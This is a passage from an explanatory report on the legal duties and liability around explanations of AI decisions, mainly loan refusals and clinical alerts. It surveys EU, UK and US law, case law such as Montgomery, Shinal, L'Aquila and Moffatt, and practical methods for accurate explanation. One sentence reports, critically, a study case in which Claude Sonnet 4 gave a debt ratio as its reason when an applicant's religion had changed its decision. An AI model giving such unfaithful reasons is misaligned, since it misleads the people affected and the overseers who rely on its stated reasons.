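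The Omnibus does support the flow of information from suppliers to the provider of a high-risk system. Companies that supply models or components for such a system must agree in writing what information and technical access they will give its provider, and they can now be fined if they break this rule. This helps the company that builds the lending software, but not the bank that rents it. This duty has also been postponed.

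Until then, the bank has to get what it needs by contract. The most useful things would be the inputs used in each decision, a way to rerun an application with changed figures, and test results for customers like its own. With the first two, it could produce the kind of explanation the Court of Justice described, and its consultants could pass it on.

Without them, the consultants can still say that AI was involved, which data the bank supplied and how to ask for a review, but they can't truthfully say why the model refused the application. The bank could have an employee reassess the application and explain their own reasons, or it could stop using the model for such decisions. It cannot lawfully give reasons that merely sound likely. If it does, who pays for the harm depends on the rules on fault and damages.

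### The duties compared

| Duty | What the organisation must explain or do | Who owes it | What triggers it | Is sight of the model's internals necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The procedure and principles actually applied, including which personal data it used and how | The controller, which may be a credit agency | A request from someone subject to a solely automated decision with serious effects | Usually not, but someone must be able to establish what the model did, for example by rerunning it |
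| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The assessment, the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its effects on the decision | The lender, through a person | A request, if the assessment involved automated processing of personal data | Usually not, on the same condition |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(9) | That the assessment was automated, the right to a human assessment, and how to contest the decision | The lender | A refusal, without any request | No |
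| AI Act, Article 86 | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | The deployer | A request after a significant decision based on a high-risk system listed in Annex III; probably little effect before 2 December 2027 | Not if a person decided for their own reasons; otherwise the deployer needs the provider's help |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Nothing to the recipient; it must support staff in developing AI literacy | Providers and deployers | Any provision or use of an AI system | No |
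| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Information about the decision, with a chance to respond, obtain human intervention and contest it | The controller | A significant, solely automated decision | Probably not, though the required detail is unsettled |
| *Tameside* duty (UK) | Nothing directly; it must make reasonable inquiries, which on Huq's argument include the AI system's reliability | The public authority | A decision by an official, including one who acts on AI advice | No, but it needs evidence of how well the system works |
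| Regulation B (US) | The specific and accurate principal reasons | The lender | A credit refusal or similar decision, with or without AI | Not by staff, but the lender needs a reliable way to identify the reasons |

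## Who is liable when a relayed explanation is wrong

A customer who was given a false reason for a loan refusal might sue the consultant who gave it, the bank that employs her or the company that built the model. Unless a statute gives him an easier route, he will usually have to prove negligence. That means showing that the defendant owed him a duty of care, did not take reasonable care, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. Causation is often the hardest part to prove. The bank refused the loan before anyone explained why, so the false reason can only have deprived him of what he would have gained from hearing the true one.

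He therefore has to show that a true explanation would have led him to challenge the refusal, and that the challenge would have succeeded. Civil courts generally require this to be more likely than not. At the invented bank that wrongly refused 100 of 1,000 applicants, a customer who knows nothing else about his case has a 10% chance of having been wrongly refused. To get past 50%, he needs evidence about his own application, such as a wrong income figure on file.

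### What a patient should have been told

Courts have worked out these rules most fully for patients whose doctors told them too little. The leading British case is the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who has diabetes, gave birth in a Scottish hospital in 1999. Diabetic women tend to have larger babies, and there was a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck. Her doctor did not warn her, believing that most women who heard of the risk would ask for a caesarean and that this was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and lack of oxygen left him with serious disabilities.

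An older precedent judged a doctor's failure to disclose a risk mainly by what other responsible doctors would have disclosed. The Supreme Court replaced it with a test of material risk. Doctors must take reasonable care to make a patient aware of any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think significant. They must also disclose a risk if they know or should know that this particular patient would think it significant. The duty extends to reasonable alternative treatments, but the court held in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) that professional judgement determines which alternatives are reasonable.

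Whether a risk is material doesn't depend only on its probability. The court cited an Australian case in which a risk of blindness in one eye mattered more to the patient because she was already blind in the other. A doctor also can't satisfy the duty by overwhelming the patient with technical detail or collecting a signature.

If a doctor recommends an invasive procedure mainly because of an AI alert, and four out of five such alerts are false alarms, a reasonable patient would probably want to know that. Few patients would choose differently after hearing how the model computes its score. A doctor could therefore meet a disclosure duty like the one in *Montgomery* without knowing how the model works, as long as somebody has measured its errors. *Montgomery* concerned the risks of treatment rather than the reliability of a diagnosis, so a court would have to extend it to cover AI alerts.

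The lower courts had rejected Montgomery's claim on causation. They asked what she would have done if told of the very small risk of grave injury to the baby, and found that she would not have chosen a caesarean. The Supreme Court held that they should have asked about the much larger risk of the baby's shoulders getting stuck. It relied heavily on her doctor's testimony that she would have requested a caesarean if told of that risk. Most claimants will not have testimony from the defendant's side that helps them prove causation.

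### Can a doctor leave the explaining to someone else?

Pennsylvania's highest court has ruled that a surgeon must personally give the patient the information needed for consent. The patient in that case, Megan Shinal, had a brain tumour that had grown back. In November 2007 she and her surgeon, Steven Toms, discussed whether he should try to remove all of it or operate less aggressively. According to Robeznieks, in *Informed-consent ruling may have “far-reaching, negative impact”*, she later asked his physician assistant about scarring, radiation and the date of the surgery. At an appointment, the assistant gave her more information and she signed the consent form. During the operation an artery was perforated, and she suffered a stroke, brain injury and partial blindness.

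In *Shinal v. Toms*, a patient and her surgeon disputed whether information from his assistant counted toward her informed consent. Shinal did not claim that Toms had operated negligently or that the assistant had told her anything false. The trial judge told the jury that it could consider the assistant's information, and the jury found for Toms. In 2017 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court ordered a new trial by four votes to three. It held that a surgeon needs to talk directly with the patient to be confident that she understands the risks and alternatives, and to learn what she expects. Allen and colleagues add that the assistant had not recorded which operation Shinal had chosen. They also observe that a legal system that forbids delegation to a health professional is unlikely to accept delegation to a chatbot.

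Justice Max Baer dissented. He pointed out that the state's statute required doctors to obtain informed consent but not to supply all the information themselves. He also feared that seriously ill patients would wait longer to see a doctor. According to *Delegation of Physician Responsibility in Obtaining Informed Consent*, he thought staff could inform patients while the doctor stayed liable. This is close to the General Medical Council's position in the UK.

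Pennsylvania's legislature largely sided with the dissenters. After the state's medical society campaigned for a change (PAMED, 2021), the governor signed Act 61 on 30 June 2021. The act, which began as *Senate Bill No. 425* (Pennsylvania General Assembly, 2021), lets a doctor delegate the task of obtaining consent to a "qualified practitioner" such as a physician assistant, a nurse practitioner or a doctor in training. The delegate must know the patient's condition and the procedure. A patient can still insist that the doctor answer a question or obtain the consent.

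Under the Pennsylvania statute, a patient can prove causation by showing that the missing information would have been a *substantial factor* in the patient's decision. This is easier than proving that the patient would have refused the operation. A borrower who was refused a loan has no equivalent way to prove causation, because he had no decision to make about the loan.

Act 61 allows delegation only to someone with knowledge of the patient and the procedure. Requiring relevant knowledge would be sensible for AI explanations too, but a nurse could meet the Act's requirement without knowing anything about a model that had recommended the operation.

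### The official who reassured L'Aquila

The courts in *Montgomery* and *Shinal* dealt with information that patients did not receive, or received from the wrong person. The L'Aquila case concerned an intermediary who told people more than the experts had said.

Small earthquakes had shaken the Italian town of L'Aquila for months. Crispi (2018), in *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*, counts about 50 in January 2009, at least 60 in February and more than 100 in March. A local amateur alarmed residents further by predicting a strong earthquake from radon gas measurements. On 31 March the national Civil Protection Department brought members of its Major Risks Commission there to assess the situation.

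The scientists at the meeting did not regard the tremors as a warning, but they did not rule out a strong earthquake. According to minutes quoted by Blitz Quotidiano, Enzo Boschi said that many small earthquakes do not in themselves signal a larger one, and Franco Barberi said much the same. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that Giulio Selvaggi later told the appeal court that the scientists had shown a map placing L'Aquila in the highest hazard category.

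Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, was not an earthquake expert. In a television interview, he said the scientific community had told him there was no danger, because the tremors were continuously discharging energy. When a journalist prompted him, he encouraged people to stop worrying and have a glass of wine, according to Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake*.

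De Bernardinis recorded the interview a few hours before the meeting, but it aired afterwards, so viewers could easily take it for the experts' conclusion. Some press reports, including one by AGI (2016), say the interview took place after the meeting, but the appeal court found that it came first. Lucibella reports that the minutes do not address the energy theory. Several of the scientists rejected the theory at the trial, though none had publicly contradicted him before the earthquake.

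Residents customarily went outdoors after a strong tremor. Two tremors of about magnitude 4 struck late on 5 April and early on 6 April, and some people who would once have left their homes stayed inside. *At Fault?* (Hall, 2011) describes a resident, Vittorini, who remembered the reassurances and persuaded his family to stay in their apartment. At 3:32 a.m. an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 destroyed much of the town and killed 309 people.

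In 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Two years later an appeal court cleared the scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, upheld both results in November 2015, as Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports.

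### Why only one conviction survived

The trial judge had held all seven men responsible for everything that came out of the meeting. The appeal court regarded the meeting as an informal gathering and examined what each man had said. It found no evidence that the science of the time supported a different assessment from the one the scientists gave. The scientists also had no duty to inform the public, which was the department's job. One of them spoke to television stations, but he said only that nobody can predict earthquakes, and no witness named his words as a reason for staying indoors.

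De Bernardinis's department did have that duty. The appeal court found him negligent because he had made scientific claims outside his expertise without waiting to hear the experts, and reassured people without any basis. At the press conference after the meeting, he did not correct himself and added that he expected nothing stronger than the tremors so far. The court thought he should have foreseen that people would drop their precautions and take his opinion for the commission's.

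The prosecution still had to prove that his words had led people to stay indoors and die. The trial judge relied on an anthropologist's theory that official communication shapes how communities behave. The appeal court rejected this theory as scientifically unvalidated and started instead from common experience, which suggests that people tend to follow authoritative public advice backed by science. It then looked for evidence about each victim:

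- whether the person used to go outside after tremors;
- whether De Bernardinis's words had reached them and reassured them;
- whether they had changed their habit for that reason.

Of the 29 deaths in the case, the court convicted him over 13 and acquitted him over 16.

Crispi reports several criticisms of this reasoning. The court showed that De Bernardinis could have foreseen that people would feel reassured, but manslaughter requires that he could have foreseen deaths. Since nobody could predict the earthquake, the court in effect treated an event he could not rule out as one he could foresee. He had also stated that he was speaking as an operational official and not as a scientist. The foreseeability objection seems strong in criminal law, but the disclaimer helps him less because he went on to relay what scientists had told him.

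Like De Bernardinis, a nurse who tells a family "the AI has ruled out sepsis", when the system has only given a low score, attributes to a trusted source an assurance it did not give. Her legal position is different, because he was a senior official in a department with a duty to inform the public, and Italian criminal law does not govern negligence claims elsewhere. But the kind of evidence the appeal court wanted, showing what the person used to do, what they heard and what they did differently, would strengthen almost any claim based on a false reassurance.

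### Suing the staff member

Employees are in principle liable for their own negligence, but a claim against one who passed on a wrong explanation in good faith will often fail. A consultant who accurately reads out the bank's page, with no reason to doubt it, has probably taken reasonable care. The customer's loss is also usually financial, and English law restricts claims for financial loss caused by careless words. In *Williams v Natural Life Health Foods* (1998), the House of Lords held that a company director was not liable for misleading advice unless he had personally assumed responsibility for it. Courts may be stricter with professionals. In *Merrett v Babb* (2001), the Court of Appeal held an employed surveyor personally liable for a careless house valuation.

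Inventing a reason is legally riskier than repeating a wrong one. In English law, *deceit* covers a false statement that the speaker knows is untrue, does not believe, or makes without caring whether it is true. A consultant who makes up an income threshold because the customer can't check it comes close to that description. Employees are liable for their own deceit even when they are acting for their employer.

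The customer would still have to prove that the consultant meant him to act on the statement, that he acted on it, and that he lost money. If he accepted the refusal, he would have to show that he would otherwise have contested it and won. A more convincing invented reason also makes him less likely to discover that he has a claim.

Doctors face more liability than loan consultants because they normally make the final decision. Mansi and colleagues state that US doctors who make the final decision using a system their own hospital built are fully liable for any resulting harm. They suggest that doctors need to know which information from a system could become evidence in a lawsuit. A note that records what the alert showed, what the doctor told the patient and why the doctor went ahead could help either side.

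### Suing the employer

Claimants usually prefer to sue the employer, which has more money and is generally liable for negligence that its staff commit at work. Montgomery brought her claim against the health board rather than the doctor it employed. In Pennsylvania, however, courts hold that a hospital is not liable when a surgeon fails to obtain informed consent, because the hospital does not control the surgeon's conversation with the patient.

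An employer can also be at fault itself, for example if it gives staff a misleading screen, doesn't train them or pushes them to reassure people. A claimant who can show this doesn't have to prove that any individual employee was careless.

The closest decision about wrong information from an organisation's AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death. A chatbot on the airline's website told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow refunds after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

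Moffatt won on *negligent misrepresentation*, also called negligent misstatement in other common-law countries. The tribunal found that the airline owed him a duty of care as its customer, that the chatbot's statement was misleading, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that he had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. It saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. The airline also argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal rejected this argument, which in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

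The decision does not bind other courts, and it involved a price policy with no human intermediary. Still, if a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells a customer, it would struggle to deny responsibility for a consultant who reads similar output aloud. A refused borrower would find causation harder to prove than Moffatt did. Moffatt had a screenshot and bought a ticket because of what it showed, and the tribunal could work out his loss from the two fares. The borrower may have no record of what the consultant said, and his loss depends on what a review that never took place would have decided.

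Statutes can make some of these claims easier. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, a person can claim compensation for financial or emotional harm caused by a breach, which could include a false explanation of an automated decision. The person must still prove harm, as the EU's Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023). The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows an individual to claim actual damages and up to $10,000 in punitive damages from a private lender.

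A company that misdescribes who makes its decisions can face legal claims for that alone. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, patients alleged that the insurer had used an algorithm in place of doctors to refuse care. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of their claims but let those for breach of contract continue, because the insurer had stated in its documents that clinical staff made the decisions. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true. A customer would not need technical expertise to prove that a company said people made its decisions when software did.

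### The learned intermediary doctrine

Under the *learned intermediary doctrine* in US law, the maker of a prescription drug can usually meet its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the doctor, and relying on the doctor to pass the warning on. The phrase comes from *Sterling Drug v. Cornish*, a 1966 federal appeals court decision. Courts reason that a doctor understands the drug's risks and knows the patient, and so can weigh those risks against the patient's needs. Most states apply the doctrine, often to medical devices as well.

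A developer of diagnostic AI could argue that it has done the same by telling hospitals how often the system is wrong and where not to use it. The fact sheet for Sepsis Watch is much like a drug label in this respect. Doctors cannot inspect the model, but they also prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands. The doctrine requires knowledge of the risks, and trials can measure those without explaining them.

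The argument is weaker when the doctor can't turn the warning into advice for a particular patient. A drug label lists known risk factors, such as pregnancy or kidney disease. A developer may know only that its model is wrong in 10% of cases, not which ones. The error rate can also change when the model moves to another hospital or the developer updates it, whereas a drug stays chemically the same.

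In *Hollis v. Dow Corning* (1995), a case about a ruptured breast implant, Canada's Supreme Court held that a manufacturer can rely on a doctor to warn patients only if the doctor's knowledge of the risks approaches its own. An AI developer would fail that condition if it had test results for patients like those at a particular hospital but gave the hospital's doctors only an overall accuracy figure. In the US, the American Law Institute's influential *Restatement (Third) of Torts* likewise says that a manufacturer should warn patients directly if it has reason to know that doctors will not be able to reduce the risk.

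Causation has an extra step here because the warning has to pass through the doctor. Many US courts require the patient to prove that a better warning would have changed the doctor's decision to prescribe. In *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), California's Supreme Court held that a patient can instead show that the doctor would have passed on the stronger warning, and that a prudent person in the patient's position would then have refused the treatment. The court in *Hollis* did not even require the patient to prove that her doctor would have passed the warning on.

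The doctrine could reasonably protect a developer whose customers are doctors with relevant test results, time to think and the power to disregard the output. It fits the German loan consultants badly, because they could not overrule the software and they understood why loans fail but not the model's errors.

### Product liability and other claims against developers

A patient in the EU may soon be able to claim against a developer without proving that it was careless. The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software and AI systems. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts consider its presentation and instructions when judging this.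 A display that leads nurses to read a risk score of 60 as a 60% chance of illness might therefore count as a defect, if the misreading injures a patient.

The directive helps claimants who would struggle to prove what happened inside a complex system. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the manufacturer doesn't. The court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. It can't reduce its liability to the patient merely because a nurse's mistake contributed to the injury, though national law may let it recover part of the compensation from the nurse's employer.

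Disclosure may not be enough if the claimant's lawyers can't interpret what they receive. Mansi and colleagues cite research on US public defenders who struggled to build cases against forensic software even though they had evaluations of its performance, partly because they did not know how such tools are developed and used.

The directive does little for refused borrowers because it doesn't cover purely financial loss. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It also doesn't treat information as a product. The Court of Justice had already ruled in *Krone* (2021) that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours rather than minutes. A nurse's words are not a product either, so a patient would have to trace the harm to a fault in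 the software behind them. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to help people prove fault, but abandoned it in 2025.

Developers may also face claims under discrimination law. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleged that the company's screening software had rejected him because of his race, age and disability. A federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers who used its software, and in May 2025 allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated. But under the agency theory, an applicant can bring a claim against the developer even if the recruiter does not know why the software rejected him.

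### Do frontline staff take the blame?

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studied the Sepsis Watch nurses with Watkins, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, people often blame the nearest human, even if that person had little control over the system. She calls this person a *moral crumple zone* because they absorb the blame and so protect the reputation of the technology and its makers, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447.

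A later case partly fits her description. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and in 2023 the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but also criticised the company's safety culture and its failure to guard against inattentive drivers.

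The outcome at L'Aquila was similar in some ways, although De Bernardinis was not a junior employee. According to Physics World, the trial judge had described the experts' meeting as part of a "media operation" ordered by De Bernardinis's superior, Guido Bertolaso. A court acquitted Bertolaso in 2016, leaving De Bernardinis the only person with a final conviction. In *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico*, by Amato, Amato and colleagues (2017), Domenico Notaro argues that criminal law deals poorly with failures of collective organisation because it requires an individual to punish.

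One reply to Elish is that civil law often holds the organization liable rather than the employee. Montgomery sued the health board, Moffatt sued the airline, and a bank's customer would probably sue the bank. This protects staff from paying damages, but they can still lose their jobs or face angry customers. The finance worker described the burden of facing customers when saying of refused borrowers, "they're asking me."

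It is also fair to hold people responsible for what they control. A consultant can't change the model's decision, but she can choose not to invent a reason for it. De Bernardinis could have waited a few hours to hear what the scientists thought. If intermediaries bore no responsibility for their words, recipients would lose one of their few protections against false explanations. But employers shape those words. A consultant who has nothing true to tell a customer, and whose manager wants the customer to leave satisfied, has less choice than she appears to.

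Jurors' judgements may depend on what they learn about the software. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked US adults to judge imaginary lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. More of them sided with the patient if an AI system had flagged the abnormality than if the radiologist had worked without AI. In the brain-bleed case, they judged the radiologist less harshly when told how often the system's alerts were false alarms. A hospital that measures its system's false-alarm rate can use it to defend staff and inform patients.

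## Ways to explain accurately without seeing inside the model

A hospital that has measured its system's false-alarm rate can tell patients something true and useful about an alert, even if nobody there knows how the model produced it. Banks and public offices have similar options. Most of these methods fix only one failure, so an organisation first has to know where its explanations go wrong.

### Writing to the recipient directly

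A bank can send the customer a letter with its reasons and give the consultant a copy. If the consultant then omits the overdrafts or invents a missed payment, the customer can notice. He can also show the letter to a debt adviser.

The content of the letter matters a great deal. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) describes the FCA's experiment on credit explanations, in which 8,860 UK adults were asked to judge five invented applications and to accept or challenge each decision. Everyone saw the same applicants, but the written explanations differed. One version listed all the data available to the algorithm, with its sources and the averages for past applicants, but did not show which items the algorithm had considered. The others described only those items.

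| What the explanation contained | All five decisions judged correctly | Wrong data challenged | Reliance on a single fact challenged | Neglect of relevant facts challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All available data, with sources and averages | 82% | 92% | 77% | 51% |
| Items considered, with their importance and effect | 79% | 94% | 71% | 40% |
| Items considered, with importance, effect, sources and averages | 78% | 94% | 71% | 36% |
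| The same, plus the exact decision rule | 75% | 92% | 59% | 31% |

The first column of figures is the average share of the five decisions that people judged correctly. People who learned more about the algorithm's workings judged worse overall but felt more confident that they could challenge a mistake. A bank that chose its letter by asking customers which they liked could therefore choose badly. Nobody tested a full list of the data together with the reasons, which is what the EU's Court of Justice seems to want. The participants also judged imaginary applications, and real applicants know their own finances better.

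A letter repeats a reason exactly even if the reason is bad, and the customer may not understand it. Language models can simplify the text but may change its meaning. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* reports that GPT-4 lowered the reading level of 15 medical centres' consent forms from grade 13.9 to grade 8.9. In a Korean study of liver surgery, however, reviewers judged the risk descriptions to be worse after a language model had made the text more readable. Studies in other kinds of surgery did not show that patients understood more. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* reports that GPT-4's summaries of consent forms for cancer trials contained errors when the model added details that were not in the original. Someone at the bank should therefore check a simplified letter against the list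 of reasons, especially for statements that are not on the list.

### Scripts with forbidden wording

Many customers will still ask the person in front of them. A script gives staff sentences they can truthfully say and rules out others. Gökmen and Demir Gökmen (2026) tested a script with 120 patients awaiting planned surgery at a hospital in Ağrı, Türkiye, in *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*. Half talked with a nurse about AI for five to seven minutes. The others talked with the same nurses for nearly as long about ordinary preparation for surgery.

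The nurses explained that AI may support health professionals but does not replace them, and that the care team remains responsible for decisions. They also said that information from AI may be general or uncertain, that a professional has to interpret it for each patient, and that questions were welcome. They could vary the wording but could not suggest that AI decides a patient's care, that it is always accurate, or that its information applies to a patient without clinical interpretation. If a patient asked about their own diagnosis or operation, the nurse referred the question to the surgical or anaesthetic team.

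Shortly before surgery, anxiety averaged 9.28 in the group that heard about AI and 12.48 in the other group, on a scale from 4 to 20. The first group had started out slightly less anxious, and adjusting for that reduced the difference to 2.56 points. Patients in the first group also reported more control, clearer information, less uncertainty about AI and more trust in the clinical team.

The patients' care involved no AI system, so the nurses had no output to explain. The questionnaires measured how uncertain patients felt, not whether their beliefs were accurate, and Gökmen and Demir Gökmen acknowledge that some patients may have become wrongly certain. Everyone also knew which conversation they had had, and the questions about AI closely matched a script that only one group had heard. The trial is some evidence that staff can admit the limits of AI without alarming people, but it cannot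 show that a script makes explanations more accurate.

A bank could not copy this script unchanged. "Your care team remains responsible for the decision" was true in Ağrı, but its equivalent would have been false at the German bank, where consultants could not overrule the software. Gökmen and Demir Gökmen warn that clear communication can create trust that an institution has not earned. The bank's script would have to begin by admitting that an AI tool had made the decision, which its consultants avoided saying. It could also bar staff from giving reasons that are not on the page or making promises about the next application. Staff would need practice, since training made such a difference to medical interpreters. They would also need a referral rule like the Turkish one, because no script covers every question.

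### Decision aids and repeating back

A *patient decision aid* is a leaflet, video or website that sets out the options and the chances of benefit and harm, and helps patients decide what matters to them. Someone who knows the evidence writes it in advance, so the patient depends less on what a junior doctor remembers. A 2024 Cochrane review led by Dawn Stacey covered 209 studies of these aids. Compared with usual care, they raised knowledge scores by about 12 points out of 100 and nearly doubled the chance that a patient had an accurate idea of the risks.

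For the invented illness alert, a decision aid could use natural frequencies to explain that 40 of every 135 flagged patients are ill, and then compare a further test with immediate treatment. The hospital would have to measure those figures on its own patients, and they would not show why the model flagged a particular patient. A similar decision aid might help a refused borrower choose between correcting his data, asking for a review, applying again later and seeing a debt adviser, though the evidence for such aids comes from medical choices.

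People can misunderstand even good material, and staff can catch this by asking them to explain it back in their own words, which clinicians call *teach-back*. A doctor interviewed for *Expert recommendations on sharing medical information with patients* had added a second diabetes drug to a patient's treatment. The patient thought it replaced the first drug and stopped taking that one, and the doctor didn't find out for three months. Asking "Do you understand?" might not have helped. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a Romanian study, found a gap between how well patients thought they understood consent information and how well they did when tested.

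The evidence that teach-back improves knowledge is weak. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* cites a recent meta-analysis of adult patients and care partners that found no consistent effect on knowledge. People became more confident about managing their health and followed advice better, but the certainty of these findings was low to very low. Studies also define the method differently, and some combine it with pictures or demonstrations. Teach-back is easier to defend as a way to catch one person's misunderstanding than as a way to teach.

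One of the interviewed experts admitted that teach-back can also sound condescending. To avoid this, a consultant might ask, "I've told you a lot at once. What will you tell your partner about what happens next?" Staff can combine teach-back with a written page. The doctors in *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Hospitalization and Post-Discharge Needs* talked patients through a one-page summary and usually asked them to teach it back 10 to 15 minutes later.

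Teach-back only checks that the recipient heard what the staff member said. The German customer could have repeated "a problematic credit history" perfectly, whether or not it was the reason he was refused.

### Looking at the same evidence

Experts can sometimes manage without knowing the model's reasons if they can examine the evidence it used. For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2026), Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it developed software to predict cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from three-minute videos of infants. The developers expected clinicians to want technical explanations. To test this, they showed the clinicians predictions for nine infants, each time after the clinicians had decided on the child's care. A researcher also spent 73 hours observing the clinicians at work.

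The clinicians were slightly worried about the second infant, but the software put the risk at 1%. A specialist asked whether she could see what in the video the estimate was based on. The developers had also watched clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying a ten-second clip until they all recognised the same sign. So they added a graph of the predicted risk for each five-second segment, so that clinicians could replay the worrying parts.

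The software put the eighth infant's risk at 76%, while the clinicians thought it was low. The specialist wondered what she had missed, watched the video again and did a further assessment of the child's movements, which did not go very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to watch the child more closely.

The graph shows only the model's outputs for short clips, so nobody had to look inside the model to make it. For another infant, it led the clinicians to a clenched fist, which they considered usually coincidental without other signs. A doctor could tell the parents, "The software rated this part of the video as higher risk. I watched it again and saw a clenched fist, which doesn't worry me by itself." She would go too far if she said the fist caused the rating.

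Sporsem and colleagues studied how clinicians came to trust the predictions, not whether their decisions improved or what they told parents. The method also requires an expert and something for the expert to inspect. A loan consultant can check whether the six overdrafts on the screen appear in the account, but he lacks the expertise in default risk to overrule the model.

### Models simple enough to follow

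The bank could remove much of the difficulty by choosing a model that its staff can follow. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should use such models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She disputed the common belief that models people can follow must be less accurate. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) cites research that banks already tend to prefer simpler models that are accurate enough, though mainly for the benefit of their own developers.

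A consultant could work through the invented loan formula in front of the customer. The customer would see every reason, so nobody would have to choose which ones to list. If a figure were wrong, they could correct it and see whether the answer changed.

Yet a complete and true explanation may not help people object. The algorithm in the FCA's experiment was a simple decision tree, and the people who saw its exact rule did worst. In one case it refused an applicant who earned £180,000 and was using only 11% of the available credit, solely because of recent debt collection accounts. Of the people who saw the explanation without the rule, 71% challenged this refusal, compared with 59% of those who also saw the rule. Belton and colleagues suggest that people may check whether the algorithm followed its rule and forget to ask whether the rule makes sense. So a consultant who has shown the sum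 should also ask what it leaves out.

A simple formula can still contain an opaque input, such as a score bought from a credit agency. And if a more flexible model predicts better for this bank's customers, the simple one will wrongly refuse more of them or approve more loans that fail. The bank can measure that difference before choosing between them.

### Justifying the decision instead of explaining the model

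Górski argues that lenders should give customers a justification for the decision rather than a technical explanation of the model. He compares the lender to a judge. A judgment sets out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them to the result, and nobody expects it to describe the judge's brain activity or passing thoughts. A judge who relies on an expert witness cannot simply write that the expert decided, and in Górski's view a bank should not simply point to a credit score.

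This kind of justification would cover the customer's circumstances and the relevant legal and contractual terms, in language the customer could use to contest the refusal. Górski reads the EU's Consumer Credit Directive as already requiring it, because the directive covers the significance and effects of the processing as well as its logic. His complaint about technical explanations is fair, since a list of weights means little to most borrowers. The students who designed explanations of the retinopathy device showed how easily developers produce ones that only developers can understand.

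But the German consultants were already justifying decisions they could not explain. Górski wants justifications to use the real facts of the case. That rules out an invented income threshold, but still allows a true fact that played no part in the decision, such as the debt ratio that Claude Sonnet 4 cited when the applicant's religion had changed its decision. The Court of Justice requires an account of the principles "actually applied", so a plausible argument for the same result would not be enough.

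The comparison with judges also weakens when somebody objects. An appeal court that rejects a judge's reasons may overturn the ruling, but a borrower who disproves the bank's stated reason will still be refused if the model relied on something else. A bank can test its justifications by asking whether it would reconsider the loan if the stated reason proved wrong. It can honestly answer yes if an employee with the power to approve the loan has reassessed the application and is giving her own reasons. The bank then owes the customer both her reasons and an account of what the model did.

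Górski suggests that language models could write justifications from the case data and the output of explanation tools. He acknowledges that language models can present false information as fact, and he is working on logical rules to constrain them. Such rules might stop a language model from adding a false reason, but they would not correct unfaithful reasons supplied by the explanation tool.

### Someone who can investigate

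*Shaping Our Tools* argues that people should be able to challenge a system's decisions as well as have them explained. A front-desk consultant can make this possible by passing the case to a colleague who has the input data, can rerun the application and has the authority to change the result. That colleague may be no better at tracing a neural network but, unlike a script or leaflet, she can discover that the six overdrafts were really two, correct the figure and approve the loan.

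She also needs to know which version of the model made the decision, because the bank may have updated it since. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that US agencies keep a dossier on each AI system they use, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. A bank's investigator would want the same kind of dossier on the bank's model.

The case for such a route rests more on argument than on measured results, and many of the Dublin doctors would not have asked the senior colleagues around them, which is a reason for caution. It would help if the consultant made the referral during the meeting and gave the customer a name and a date for the reply. The bank should also count how often an investigation changes a decision. If none ever does, either the model is remarkably good or the investigators are not examining the cases properly.

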